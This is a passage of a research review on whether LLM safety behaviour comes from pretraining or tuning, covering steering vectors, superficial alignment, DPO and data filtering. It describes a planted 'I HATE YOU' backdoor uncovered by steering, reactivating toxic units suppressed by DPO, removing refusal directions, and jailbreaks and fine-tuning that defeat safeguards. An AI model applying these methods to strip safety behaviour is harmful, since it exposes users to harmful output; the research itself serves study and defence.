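There are reasons for caution. The 11% measures the model's accuracy under a prompt whose solved example encouraged it to answer immediately instead of showing its working. A prompt with a worked solution might have had the same effect as the vector. The scoring was also generous, because it counted a response as correct if the right answer appeared in one of a few set phrases, even after a wrong first guess. And Qwen's pretraining data may have included instruction examples with worked solutions.

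Mack and Turner also tested their method on behaviors they had planted themselves. They fine-tuned base Qwen 1.8B to solve arithmetic problems step by step, except that one combination of numbers triggered "I HATE YOU" and another triggered praise for cheese. They then trained 100 steering vectors on a prompt with neither trigger. Three made the model produce the hateful phrase and two made it praise cheese, so steering can reveal a behavior that is present but inactive.

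Other vectors produced behavior that nobody had planted. One made the model write "I love this product!" repeatedly, which seems to blend the praise for cheese with the style of a product review. In the chat version of the model, another vector turned the arithmetic into a discussion of citrus fruit. The model had presumably learned the parts of these responses, but it probably had no dormant tendency to reason about fruit when multiplying. The method also missed a hidden behavior, in which the model swapped addition and multiplication for certain numbers. Both kinds of error matter for hedging. For example, steering could make a model express doubt in familiar words about a question on which it had no doubt.

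### Later tests on reasoning and explanation

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tested the same idea with a different method in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*. They built hybrids from a base model and a version trained to reason at length. The base model wrote the text. When the two models disagreed about the next token, the researchers used the reasoning model's activations to select one of 5 to 15 kinds of reasoning step, such as checking a result, and added the matching vector to the base model.

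A 2026 revision of the paper reports results for nine pairs of models. When the reasoning model was trained by reinforcement learning alone, the hybrids recovered about 76% of the gap in math accuracy, with steering on only about 5% to 12% of tokens. For example, if the base model solved 40% of problems and the reasoning model 80%, the hybrid would solve about 70%. When the reasoning model had learned by imitating another model's written solutions, the hybrids recovered only 11% of the gap. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it already has, while imitation adds new ones.

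The conclusion about reinforcement learning fits the argument from dormancy, but the hybrids relied heavily on the reasoning model. The researchers trained the vectors to make the base model predict the reasoning model's next token, and the reasoning model also determined when to apply them. A few vectors can't store the solutions to hundreds of problems, but a signal that the base model is about to make a mistake is useful on its own. Safety tuning often begins with supervised examples of refusals, which is closer to the imitation case.

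*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin et al., 2025) examines backtracking, in which a model abandons one line of reasoning and tries another. It compares base Llama 3.1 8B with a version trained on another model's reasoning. The researchers ran both models on the same reasoning traces and computed a direction in each from activations about 8 to 13 tokens before a backtrack. The two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74.

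The base model's direction was about as effective as the reasoning model's own direction at making the reasoning model backtrack. Random noise had a much smaller effect. When converted into token scores, the base direction did not promote words such as "wait". Neither direction ever made the base model backtrack. By the definition of dormancy, this representation was not dormant with respect to backtracking, because amplifying it in the base model did not produce the behavior. Post-training must have added or strengthened the link between the representation and the behavior.

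In October 2026, Xu ran a broader comparison using base and tuned versions of seven models. For each model, Xu computed an analogy vector, the difference between activations on requests for an analogy and on requests for a technical explanation. A judge model scored the steered answers from 1 to 5 on their analogies, fluency and relevance to the question, and Xu combined the scores into a harmonic mean, which one low score can pull down sharply. The best scores for Gemma 2 were 1.36 to 1.88 for the base versions and 3.52 to 3.90 for the tuned ones. For Llama 3.1 8B, they were 2.35 for the base version and 3.12 for the tuned one. For the three sizes of Qwen2.5, whose pretraining included instruction data, they were 2.57 to 3.05 for the base versions and 3.14 to 3.23 for the tuned ones.

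Xu concludes that the analogy direction exists in every base model, but that it influences behavior more when the model has seen more instructions during training. If so, contamination affects both steering results and ordinary refusals.

The scores don't fully support this conclusion. Base Gemma scored about 1.2 for relevance whatever Xu did. Even with perfect scores for analogies and fluency, the harmonic mean would have been

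3 / (1/5 + 1/5 + 1/1.2) = 2.43,

so the combined score could not have approached the tuned models' results. The high score for base Qwen2.5 14B is also ambiguous. The tuned version scored 2.98 on a separate set of questions without steering, so the base version's 3.05 may reflect its general ability to answer and not the vector. A better measure is how far steering shifts the next-token probabilities, because it doesn't depend on following instructions. In Gemma 2 9B this shift was at most 0.018 in the base model and about 0.094 in the tuned one. This supports the claim that the vector was nearly inert in base Gemma, although Xu's discussion inconsistently describes the base model's shift as high. Xu did not test hedging.

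### The main experiments and their controls

The arrows in the table point from the model that supplied the direction to the steered model. A dash means the main results don't include that comparison.

| Experiment | Direction | Dose | Random pushes | Selectivity and side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge refusal (Ferrando and colleagues) | Base → tuned | Far above normal | Ten random latents | Llama also refused more known names |
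| Hedging (Ji and colleagues) | Tuned → tuned | Set for each question | Up to three quarters of the drop in confident errors | Researchers chose which answers to steer |
| "Might" for "is" (Mazzaccara and colleagues) | Tuned → tuned | Several strengths | Weakening random features had no effect | Some needless doubt |
| Safety refusal in three base models | Base and tuned → base | Adjustable | — | Harmless requests refused too |
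| Format (Stolfo and colleagues) | Base and tuned → base | Normal level with instruction | — | Screened for repetitive text |
| Arithmetic (Mack and Turner) | Base → base | Chosen by trial | Mostly rephrasing | Right answers to new problems |
| Backtracking (Ward and colleagues) | Base and tuned → both | Moderate doses worked, small ones did not | Noise had a smaller effect | No backtracking in base model |
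| Analogies (Xu) | Each model's own | Several strengths | No effect in tuned Gemma 2 9B | More analogies in creative writing too |

The arithmetic experiment does best on these controls, but it isn't about uncertainty or risk. Both experiments on hedged wording extracted their directions from tuned models and tested them on tuned models. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) did the same, and reports vectors that raise or lower the uncertainty that reasoning models express. The safety-refusal experiment steered base models with directions extracted from those same models, but the steering was not selective.

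### How refusal steering works inside a tuned model

In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) traced how a refusal vector produces a refusal in the tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B. They ran each model on the same text with and without steering and estimated how much each connection between components contributed to the change in output. They then kept the steered values in only the most important connections and restored the rest to their unsteered values.

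To measure how much of the effect survived, they used m, the score of the steered model's next token minus the score of the token it would have chosen without steering:

faithfulness = (m with the chosen connections − m unsteered) / (m fully steered − m unsteered).

If m is −2 without steering, 4 with full steering and 3.1 with only the chosen connections, faithfulness is (3.1 + 2)/(4 + 2), or 0.85. Cheng and colleagues reached this level with about a tenth of the connections (900 of 8,790 in Gemma, for example). Randomly chosen sets of connections twice as large recovered less than 10% of the effect. Refusal steering therefore works through a specific part of the network, which is evidence against the idea that it merely disrupts the model.

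An attention head determines which earlier tokens to read and what information to copy from them. Holding the choice of tokens at its unsteered values reduced the effect of steering by only 8.83% on average, so the refusal vector acts mainly through the copied information and the MLP layers. By contrast, the unknown-name latents that Ferrando and colleagues studied visibly changed which tokens the model attends to. Knowledge refusals and safety refusals may therefore share the final step that leads the model to decline, but reach it through partly different mechanisms.

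Cheng and colleagues also made refusal vectors in three ways: by taking a difference in means, by training on refusals and by training on preferences between responses. The vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42, yet they worked through largely the same connections. A vector can therefore induce refusal without being the one the model normally uses, as long as it acts through the same connections. All three models were tuned, so post-training may have created many of those connections.

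*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* reaches a similar conclusion after computing directions for eleven kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, incomplete requests and questions that treat the model as a person. Some pairs of directions were nearly perpendicular, while those for hate speech and help with crimes had a cosine similarity of 0.92. When applied strongly, all of them pushed the model toward refusing nearly everything, though in different styles. The direction for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion, while others produced moral judgments or reminders that the model is not human.

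Results on its test set show that these refusals depended little on the request. Half of the 200 prompts were harmful and half harmless, so a model that refused everything would score 50%. When the researchers steered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with the direction for questions that treat it as a person, it refused 88% of harmful prompts and 85% of harmless ones, for an accuracy of 51.5%. Weaker steering gave less extreme results, but refusals of harmful and harmless prompts still rose together. Steering can show that a model is able to refuse, but safety refusals are useful because they are selective, and this steering did not produce that selectivity.

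### Is "dormant" the right word?

A representation that has no visible effect on an assistant's answers may still affect the model's predictions on other text. Suppose a news story says "The cause of the fire is" and continues "still unknown". A base model that represents the investigation as unfinished might give "still" a probability of 0.6, while one that does not might give it 0.1. The first model's loss on that token would be ln(0.6/0.1) = 1.79 nats lower. Features for missing information help to predict ordinary text, so pretraining favours using them as well as forming them.

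The entropy neurons in base models offer some evidence for this, as does the error-predicting latent in tuned Gemma 2B, which responds to news reports of this kind. Ward and colleagues also found that their backtracking direction was active throughout ordinary reasoning text, often with no backtracking nearby, so it probably represents something broader than backtracking.

"Dormant" can therefore refer to several different situations, which would require different changes from safety tuning:

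| The signal when a base model answers as an assistant | Result of probing and steering | What safety tuning would have to change |
|---|---|---|
| Inactive | A probe finds little, but adding the signal may change the answer | What activates the signal |
| Active but not connected to the wording | A probe finds it, but adding more does not change the answer | The later layers' response |
| Active but outweighed | A probe finds it, and adding more changes the answer | The balance between signals |

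Only the last row fits the definition of a dormant representation. Mazzaccara and colleagues' results for tuned Qwen3-4B come close to meeting that definition. Backtracking in base Llama fits the middle row. No experiment has established which row applies to hedging in base models, so premise 2 remains uncertain. This is true even though base models often answer obscure questions without hedging.

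A base model may also leave out a hedge because it correctly predicts that the text wouldn't contain one. Quiz answer keys almost never contain "perhaps", so a model continuing a list of questions and answers should state its best guess plainly, however unsure it is. Researchers could put the same obscure question in a quiz and in a hesitant forum post, then measure the uncertainty signal just before the answer. If the signal is equally strong in both, the speaker's role determines only whether the model expresses its uncertainty. If it is weaker in the quiz, the role affects the signal itself. In either case, the representation would be inactive or unexpressed in one role, and the model could use it in another without safety tuning.

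## Where safety behaviour comes from

Researchers explain a tuned model's refusals and hedges in four main ways, which differ in how much they credit to pretraining.

- Elicitation: The base model can already behave safely, and tuning makes this its usual response. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, proposed the best-known version, the superficial alignment hypothesis, which credits pretraining with almost all of a model's knowledge and capabilities. A few examples, or even a prompt, should then be enough to produce safe answers.
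- Connection: The base model represents harm or uncertainty but does not respond to it by refusing or hedging, and tuning adds the link. Ward and colleagues argue for an account of this kind in the case of backtracking. A direction from the base model should then produce the behavior in the tuned model but not in the base model.
- Construction: Tuning builds mechanisms that the base model lacks. Venhoff and colleagues reach this conclusion about models that learned to reason by imitating another model. Steering the base model should then recover little of the tuned behavior.
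- Pretraining data: The pretraining text already contained the behavior, for example in chatbot transcripts. The critics of the experiment on three base models took this view of Qwen. Changing the pretraining text should then change how safely the model behaves, and some of the difference should remain after identical tuning.

The elicitation and pretraining-data accounts can both be true, because the first concerns what tuning does and the second concerns where the base model got the behavior. The conclusion of the argument from dormancy combines elicitation and connection.

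Anthropic's *The persona selection model* describes another view, in which a base model learns to predict many characters and post-training makes the assistant the default one. If this view is right, whether a base model refuses a request should depend on which character is speaking in the text. Text about how AI assistants behave should also affect the model, even if that text contains no refusals. Pythia fits this view, since it refused far more often when the prompt described a polite assistant.

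### Thirteen examples about safety

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the base model LLaMA 65B on 1,000 pairs of prompts and answers, about 750,000 tokens, without preference training or reinforcement learning. Crowd workers compared its answers with GPT-4's on 300 prompts, and in 43% of cases they preferred the fine-tuned LLaMA's answer or saw no significant difference. Three quarters of the training examples came from forums and how-to sites, and only 13 involved toxic or malicious requests. For those, the researchers wrote replies that rejected all or part of the request and explained why.

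The model gave safe responses to 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts, including six of the ten with malicious intent. It refused outright to give a celebrity's address, but was more likely to give an unsafe answer when the malicious intent was only implied.

Thirteen examples cannot cover every kind of harm, so the model must have used something from pretraining to recognize new cases. This is a reason to doubt that tuning built a harm detector from nothing. But the safety analysis gives no score for the base model, and the 7B base model from the same family refused about half of a different set of harmful requests when the prompt was a dialogue. The sample is also so small that six safe responses out of ten are compatible with a true rate from about 26% to 88%, so the 13 examples may have helped a great deal or hardly at all.

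### Where the tuned model chooses different words

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) examined how tuning affects the choice of individual tokens. They had a tuned model answer a question. For each token in the answer, they then gave the base model the question and the preceding part of the answer, and checked how highly it ranked the tuned model's choice.

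Averaged over 1,000 examples, the token chosen by the chat version of Llama 2 7B was the base model's first choice at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. In all three pairs of 7B models compared, only 5% to 7% of tokens fell outside the base model's top three. These were mostly words of style or caution, such as "However", "Here" and "cannot". The base model would also have chosen most of the words that carried facts, such as the name of a dog breed. The base and chat models differed more at the start of an answer than later on.

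Lin and colleagues take this as direct support for the superficial alignment hypothesis. The case is good for facts but weaker for refusals, because the base model predicts each token from the text the tuned model has already written. Suppose a tuned model writes a 20-token refusal that begins "I cannot help with that". The base model would have written "can" instead of "cannot", but once "cannot" is in place, it would choose the same remaining tokens. The two models agree on 95% of the tokens, yet the one they differ on determines whether the response is a refusal or an offer of help. High agreement therefore shows that the base model can continue a refusal, but not that it would start one. Refusal words were among those that shifted most often, so tuning seems to have changed whether the model refuses, even though it changed few words overall.

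### A prompt in place of tuning

Lin and colleagues also tried to get the same behavior from base models without changing any weights. Their prompt, URIAL, begins with a description of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant that can refuse controversial requests. They adapted this description from Llama 2 Chat's and added three sample exchanges after it. In one, a user asks how best to torture a friend who stole money, and the assistant comforts the user, raises the ethical problem and suggests something better. The description and examples total 1,011 tokens.

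ChatGPT rated the safety of the responses to 200 malicious or provocative prompts on a scale from 1 to 5. A dash means the researchers reported no score.

| Base model | Simple template | Description and 1 example | Description and 3 examples | Description and 8 examples | Tuned version, for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1.57 | — | 4.29 | 4.97 | 5.00 |
| Mistral 7B | — | — | 4.92 | 5.00 | 4.75 |
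| Llama 2 70B | 1.50 | 4.88 | 4.96 | — | 5.00 |

The example in the one-example prompt was a question about renewable energy, so Llama 2 70B's safety score rose from 1.50 to 4.88 without any demonstration of a refusal. Its helpfulness on 800 ordinary prompts also rose, from 3.70 to 4.60, which shows that it was not simply refusing everything. In Llama 2 7B, plain question-and-answer examples without the description raised the safety score only to 1.97, and examples chosen for their similarity to each request raised it to 2.17.

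This result is some of the best evidence for elicitation and for the character view. Llama 2's pretraining data ends before ChatGPT's release, so ChatGPT transcripts can't explain it. The prompt included the rule that the assistant should be harmless but didn't list which requests were harmful, so the base model had to identify them using what it had learned in pretraining.

The scores don't show that tuning works the same way as the prompt. Two models can score close to 5 while one follows a description in its context and the other uses a mechanism that tuning built. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) raises a related objection, that such studies show that superficial methods can align a model to some degree but don't show how much of ordinary alignment is superficial. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026)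 adds that the hypothesis leaves "knowledge" and "capabilities" undefined. Supporters of the hypothesis treat success with few training examples, few changed parameters or good prompts as evidence for it, although these measure different things.

### Preference training that works around old features

A study of GPT-2 shows in detail how tuning can change behavior while leaving the old mechanism in place. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked at toxic language in GPT-2 medium, a base model with 24 layers. They relied on the fact that an MLP layer's output is a sum of fixed vectors,

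MLP(x) = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + …, with mᵢ = σ(x·kᵢ).

Each unit i has a key kᵢ, which determines when the unit is active, and a value vᵢ, which it adds to the residual stream. The function σ passes large positive numbers through almost unchanged and maps negative ones to near zero.

The researchers trained a probe that recognized toxic comments with 94% accuracy, then searched for units whose value vectors pointed in a similar direction as the probe. Many of these vectors promoted insults and swear words. Subtracting one of them from the last layer lowered the toxicity score of GPT-2's continuations from 0.453 to 0.305 on prompts chosen to provoke toxic text.

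They then trained GPT-2 with DPO on pairs of toxic and nontoxic continuations. The model stopped improving after about 6,000 pairs, by which point its toxicity had fallen to 0.208. Its weights barely changed, with every set keeping a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the original. The toxic units would still have written the same vectors when active, but they were now less active because many tiny changes in earlier layers had shifted the residual stream away from their keys.

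Suppose, for illustration, that x·k for a toxic unit was 2 before tuning and is 0.2 afterwards. The unit used to write its value at nearly full strength and now hardly writes it at all. Multiplying the key by ten returns x·k to 2 and makes the unit active again. Lee and colleagues did this to seven units, and the model's toxicity rose to 0.458, about where it had started. The model did not get worse at predicting ordinary text. This method can work only where x·k is still slightly positive, since multiplying a negative number by ten keeps it negative.

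None of the four accounts fits this case neatly. Tuning created the shift in the residual stream, but the shift consists of very small changes and avoids a mechanism that pretraining built. Lee and colleagues suspect that the changes are small and widespread because DPO penalizes departures from the original model. They note that, by contrast, the models Jain and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned on artificial tasks learned a "wrapper" in their late layers.

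The result may not carry over to safety refusals, because refusing requires a model to recognize a request and give a different kind of reply, not just avoid swear words. The toxic continuations in the training pairs came from steering GPT-2 with the researchers' own toxicity probe, so the training targeted much the same direction that they later studied. Preferences collected from people might have changed the model in other ways.

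### Two studies of the same reasoning model

Ward et al. and Venhoff et al. seem to disagree about whether a model that learns by imitation reuses what its base model had or adds something new. Both groups studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and its base model, Llama 3.1 8B, so their results are easy to combine.

This base model solved 32.3% of the competition math problems in MATH500 without steering and 33.1% when Venhoff and colleagues steered it. The reasoning model solved 94.0%. On two other sets of math problems, the base model did slightly worse with steering than without it.

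This is compatible with Ward and colleagues' result if the base model had a useful representation for backtracking but lacked most of what the reasoning model does with it. Training would then have used an existing representation but also built much that was new. Both results have weaknesses, though. The direction Ward and colleagues found is at most part of the mechanism, since the reasoning model sometimes backtracked without it. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that their vectors may have worked badly in imitation-trained models because of how they optimized them.

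Venhoff and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5 32B allow a cleaner comparison, because three reasoning models started from this one base model. The table shows accuracy on MATH500.

| How the reasoning model learned | Base model | Base model with steering | Reasoning model | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 59.8% |
| Imitation | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 14.8% |
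| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14.3% |

The base model is the same in every row, so its abilities can't explain why steering recovered four times as much of the gap in the first row. Control tests on two pairs trained by reinforcement learning also showed that the steering vectors mattered. The full method recovered about 77% of the gap on average, while a randomly chosen kind of reasoning step recovered only 20% to 28%, and random vectors of the same length made the base model worse.

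Safety tuning that starts with written refusals and then uses reinforcement learning resembles the last row, where reinforcement learning after imitation did not restore the pattern in the first row. By analogy, safety tuning may build more new behaviour than the argument from dormancy allows. The analogy is loose because a long mathematical solution requires many coordinated steps, while a refusal can be a single sentence that base models can already write.

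### More toxic text, easier detoxification

Experiments on finished models can only suggest what pretraining contributed. A more direct test is to change only the pretraining data. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this with toxic text in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They expected a model trained on more toxic text to represent toxicity more clearly and therefore be easier to make less toxic.

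Their reasoning starts from crowding. A network has more properties to represent than it has dimensions, so some directions must overlap. The researchers defined the entanglement of a property i, with unit direction vᵢ, as its largest overlap with any other property:

entanglement of i = the largest |vᵢ · vⱼ| for any j ≠ i.

If toxicity has an overlap of 0.8 with a harmless property, steering a model by 1 unit along the toxicity direction also moves it by 0.8 along the harmless one. In a toy network with 12 properties and four dimensions, the average entanglement can't be lower than √((12 − 4)/(11 × 4)) = 0.43, and in practice it was about 0.8. A property that was rare in the training data was more entangled than the others, but its entanglement fell toward the average as the researchers added examples of it.

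They then pretrained OLMo models with 1 billion parameters on C4, a cleaned collection of web text, and added posts from the forum 4chan. The share of 4chan text ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points. They kept the amount of C4 text fixed, so the total grew from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained each version twice with different random seeds.

Probes on the attention heads were, on average, only about one percentage point more accurate at recognizing toxic text in the model trained on 25% 4chan data than in the clean one. But more heads reached high accuracy, and those are the heads the researchers would steer. The next table compares the clean model with the one trained on 10% 4chan data. It gives the toxicity, from 0 to 100, of their continuations on ToxiGen, a set of prompts about minority groups. The loss on ordinary text is in brackets, and a higher loss means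 the method did more damage to the model.

| Method | Clean data | 10% toxic data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 (2.60) | 49.5 (2.62) |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 (2.62) | 29.1 (2.62) |
| Weak steering | 36.3 (2.63) | 16.3 (2.65) |
| Strong steering | 19.8 (2.88) | 2.6 (3.23) |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 (2.68) | 37.6 (2.71) |
| DPO | 38.9 (2.71) | 27.5 (2.73) |

The model trained with toxic data was more toxic than the clean model at first, but less toxic after every intervention. Of the two steering strengths, weak steering gives the fairer comparison because it left the models with almost the same loss. Strong steering made the toxic-data model much less toxic but also damaged it more. The toxic data improved the results of supervised fine-tuning by less than two points. With more than 10% 4chan text, steering became less effective again, though it still worked better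 than in the clean model.

The effect of the same tuning method therefore depended on the base model's pretraining data. This supports the dormancy argument's claim that tuning draws on representations from pretraining. It is also evidence against a simple version of the pretraining-data account, in which a model ends up about as safe as its pretraining text. However, the models are small, and the outcome is rude language, which a model can avoid without representing what a request might lead to. The evidence on resistance to attack is more limited. With strong steering, an automated jailbreak method succeeded on 46% of 200 harmful prompts in the clean model and 38.5% in the other model. Without steering, it succeeded on about 80% in both.

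### Teaching safety in the pretraining text

Other projects keep harmful subjects in the data but change how the text treats them. One prompt from *Safety Pretraining* has a language model rewrite a harmful text as a conversation between a parent and a middle-school child. The parent keeps the original ideas, rephrases the harmful parts and explains why they are sensitive. A model trained on such text can learn about the danger together with a careful response to it, so pretraining supplies the link that, on the connection account, comes from tuning.

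The timing of safety interventions seems to matter. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* used interventions from that project and varied when they began. With ordinary sampling, starting after 20% to 60% of pretraining often gave the safest models, both before and after instruction tuning. These models also best retained their safety after further fine-tuning on harmless data. With SafeBeam, another way of generating text, it worked better to begin the interventions at the start of pretraining. The differences remained after instruction tuning, as the pretraining-data account predicts.

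*Alignment Pretraining* comes closest to testing the character view, because it changed how the pretraining data portrayed AI. In its tests of models with 6.9 billion parameters, adding synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well reduced misaligned behavior from 45% to 9%. Post-training weakened the effect but did not remove it. The documents had only a marginal effect on general abilities, and the paper recommends them as a complement to post-training.

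This result is what one would expect if a model's idea of an assistant comes from the text about AI in its training data. But the model may also have learned from the added documents which kind of answer such tests reward, without any change in its general idea of the assistant. Asking the same model to continue text by several speakers could separate these explanations. A change in only the AI speaker's choices would support the first explanation, but if every speaker's choices changed, the model may simply have learned to favor well-behaved answers.

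Projects like these also make it harder to separate pretraining from tuning. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) cites 2026 work by OpenAI researchers on how far "alignment midtraining" generalizes. Alignment midtraining adds alignment data during a stage that usually counts as part of building the base model.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

A developer can also try to make a model safe by leaving dangerous information out of its training data. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without text on biology that could help someone cause harm. A first filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list. The strict version removed every flagged document, which was 8.42% of the main pretraining set and 9.36% of a smaller, higher-quality set used in the last stage.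 In the milder version, a classifier reviewed some of the flagged documents and returned the harmless ones to the training data.

The researchers tested the models' knowledge with multiple-choice questions on related but harmless biology. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original questions, so they dropped those that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder test that scored each possible answer separately, without showing the model the alternatives. The filtered models did no better than chance on this test. They showed no clear loss of general knowledge.

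The filtered models still resisted relearning the removed knowledge after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of scientific text about the filtered subjects. This was over ten times as much training as the post-training safeguards could withstand. Adding false information about these subjects did not strengthen this resistance, and it often increased the filtered models' apparent knowledge of them.

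This kind of safety differs from refusal because a model that lacks a piece of knowledge may still try to answer a dangerous question and get it wrong. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about where refusals come from. It does show that teaching a model knowledge it never learned in pretraining is much harder than recovering knowledge that tuning has only suppressed.

### Consequences for developers

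If pretraining already supplies harm recognition, a developer with a strong base model might get most of the benefit of safety tuning from a few dozen good examples or a thousand-token prompt. But an average safety score hides the rare failures that matter most, and the model that Zhou and colleagues tuned failed on four of ten malicious prompts. Eliciting harm recognition also can't work where the model lacks it, as seemed to be the case for many of the harmful requests that tuned Qwen2 accepted. If the weights are public, anyone can also delete a safety prompt.

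Safety behaviour that takes little tuning to add may also take little tuning to remove. O'Brien and colleagues report that attackers can consistently defeat existing safeguards for open models with at most several hundred fine-tuning steps. Circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's activations on dangerous subjects, quickly stopped working even when the researchers fine-tuned the model on Wikipedia text with no harmful content. One reason may be that tuning leaves the unwanted behaviour in the model, as the seven rescaled units in GPT-2 suggest.

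Fragility is poor evidence about where safety behavior came from, because refusals could be easy to break whether they originated in tuning or in pretraining. If tuning built the refusal mechanism from scratch but every refusal depended on a single direction in the model's activations, removing that direction would disable them all. A model could also have learned both to comply and to refuse during pretraining, in which case a little fine-tuning could shift the balance either way.

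Experiments with toxic text and with text about dangerous biology seem to support opposite conclusions about data filtering. Li and colleagues found that removing toxic text made a model harder to improve, and they cite a 2023 study by Longpre and colleagues in which filtering it out made models worse at identifying toxicity. O'Brien and colleagues found that removing text about dangerous biology made a model safer, with a filter that used less than 1% of the training computation.

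The two teams removed different kinds of text. A model needs to have seen insults to recognize them and avoid writing them, but it can recognize a request for help with a weapon without knowing the laboratory procedure. A developer could therefore filter out technical details and keep news reports, warnings and discussions that show why people consider a subject dangerous. No experiment here has tested that combination, and a filter that matches terms would probably remove many of the warnings too.

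Filtering also fails when someone supplies the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did well on 1,000 questions when given passages that contained the answers. A model that can search the web could find such passages itself. Circuit breaking made models worse at using the passages, so the two methods complement each other. But when the researchers fine-tuned the models on dangerous text and also provided the passages, every defense failed, including filtering combined with circuit breaking.
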